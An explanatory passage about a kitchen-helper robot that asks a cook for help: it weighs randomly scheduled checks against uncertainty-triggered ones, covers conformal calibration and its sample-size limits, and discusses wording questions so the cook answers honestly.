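No published study seems to have tested whether scheduled checks correct false calm. The nearest evidence is from Liu and colleagues, who compared a robot that asked for help when it was uncertain with one that asked equally often but at random moments. Random help raised average success by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for help requested when uncertain. On one of the four sets of tasks, the robot did slightly worse with random help than with none. A scheduled check is therefore unlikely to improve what the robot is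 doing at that moment. Its benefit has to come from exposing a mistake that the robot would otherwise keep repeating.

Checks also cover the moments when the robot is neither uncertain nor surprised, which its other questions miss. If the robot calibrates only on answers to those other questions, its examples come from a different distribution than the situations in which it plans to keep quiet, and the conformal guarantee no longer holds. Randomly timed checks would fill this gap, but at two an evening, it would take 200 evenings to collect as many examples as KnowNo used, and the cook's habits may well have changed by then. The basic formula works with as few as 19 examples, or about ten evenings' worth, but a cutoff based on so few would depend heavily on which ten evenings they were.

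The wording of the question matters too, since a polite cook may say "it's fine" even when it isn't. Asking "Cheese now, or after the pepperoni?" would probably get a more honest answer than asking whether everything is all right, because neither reply sounds like a complaint.
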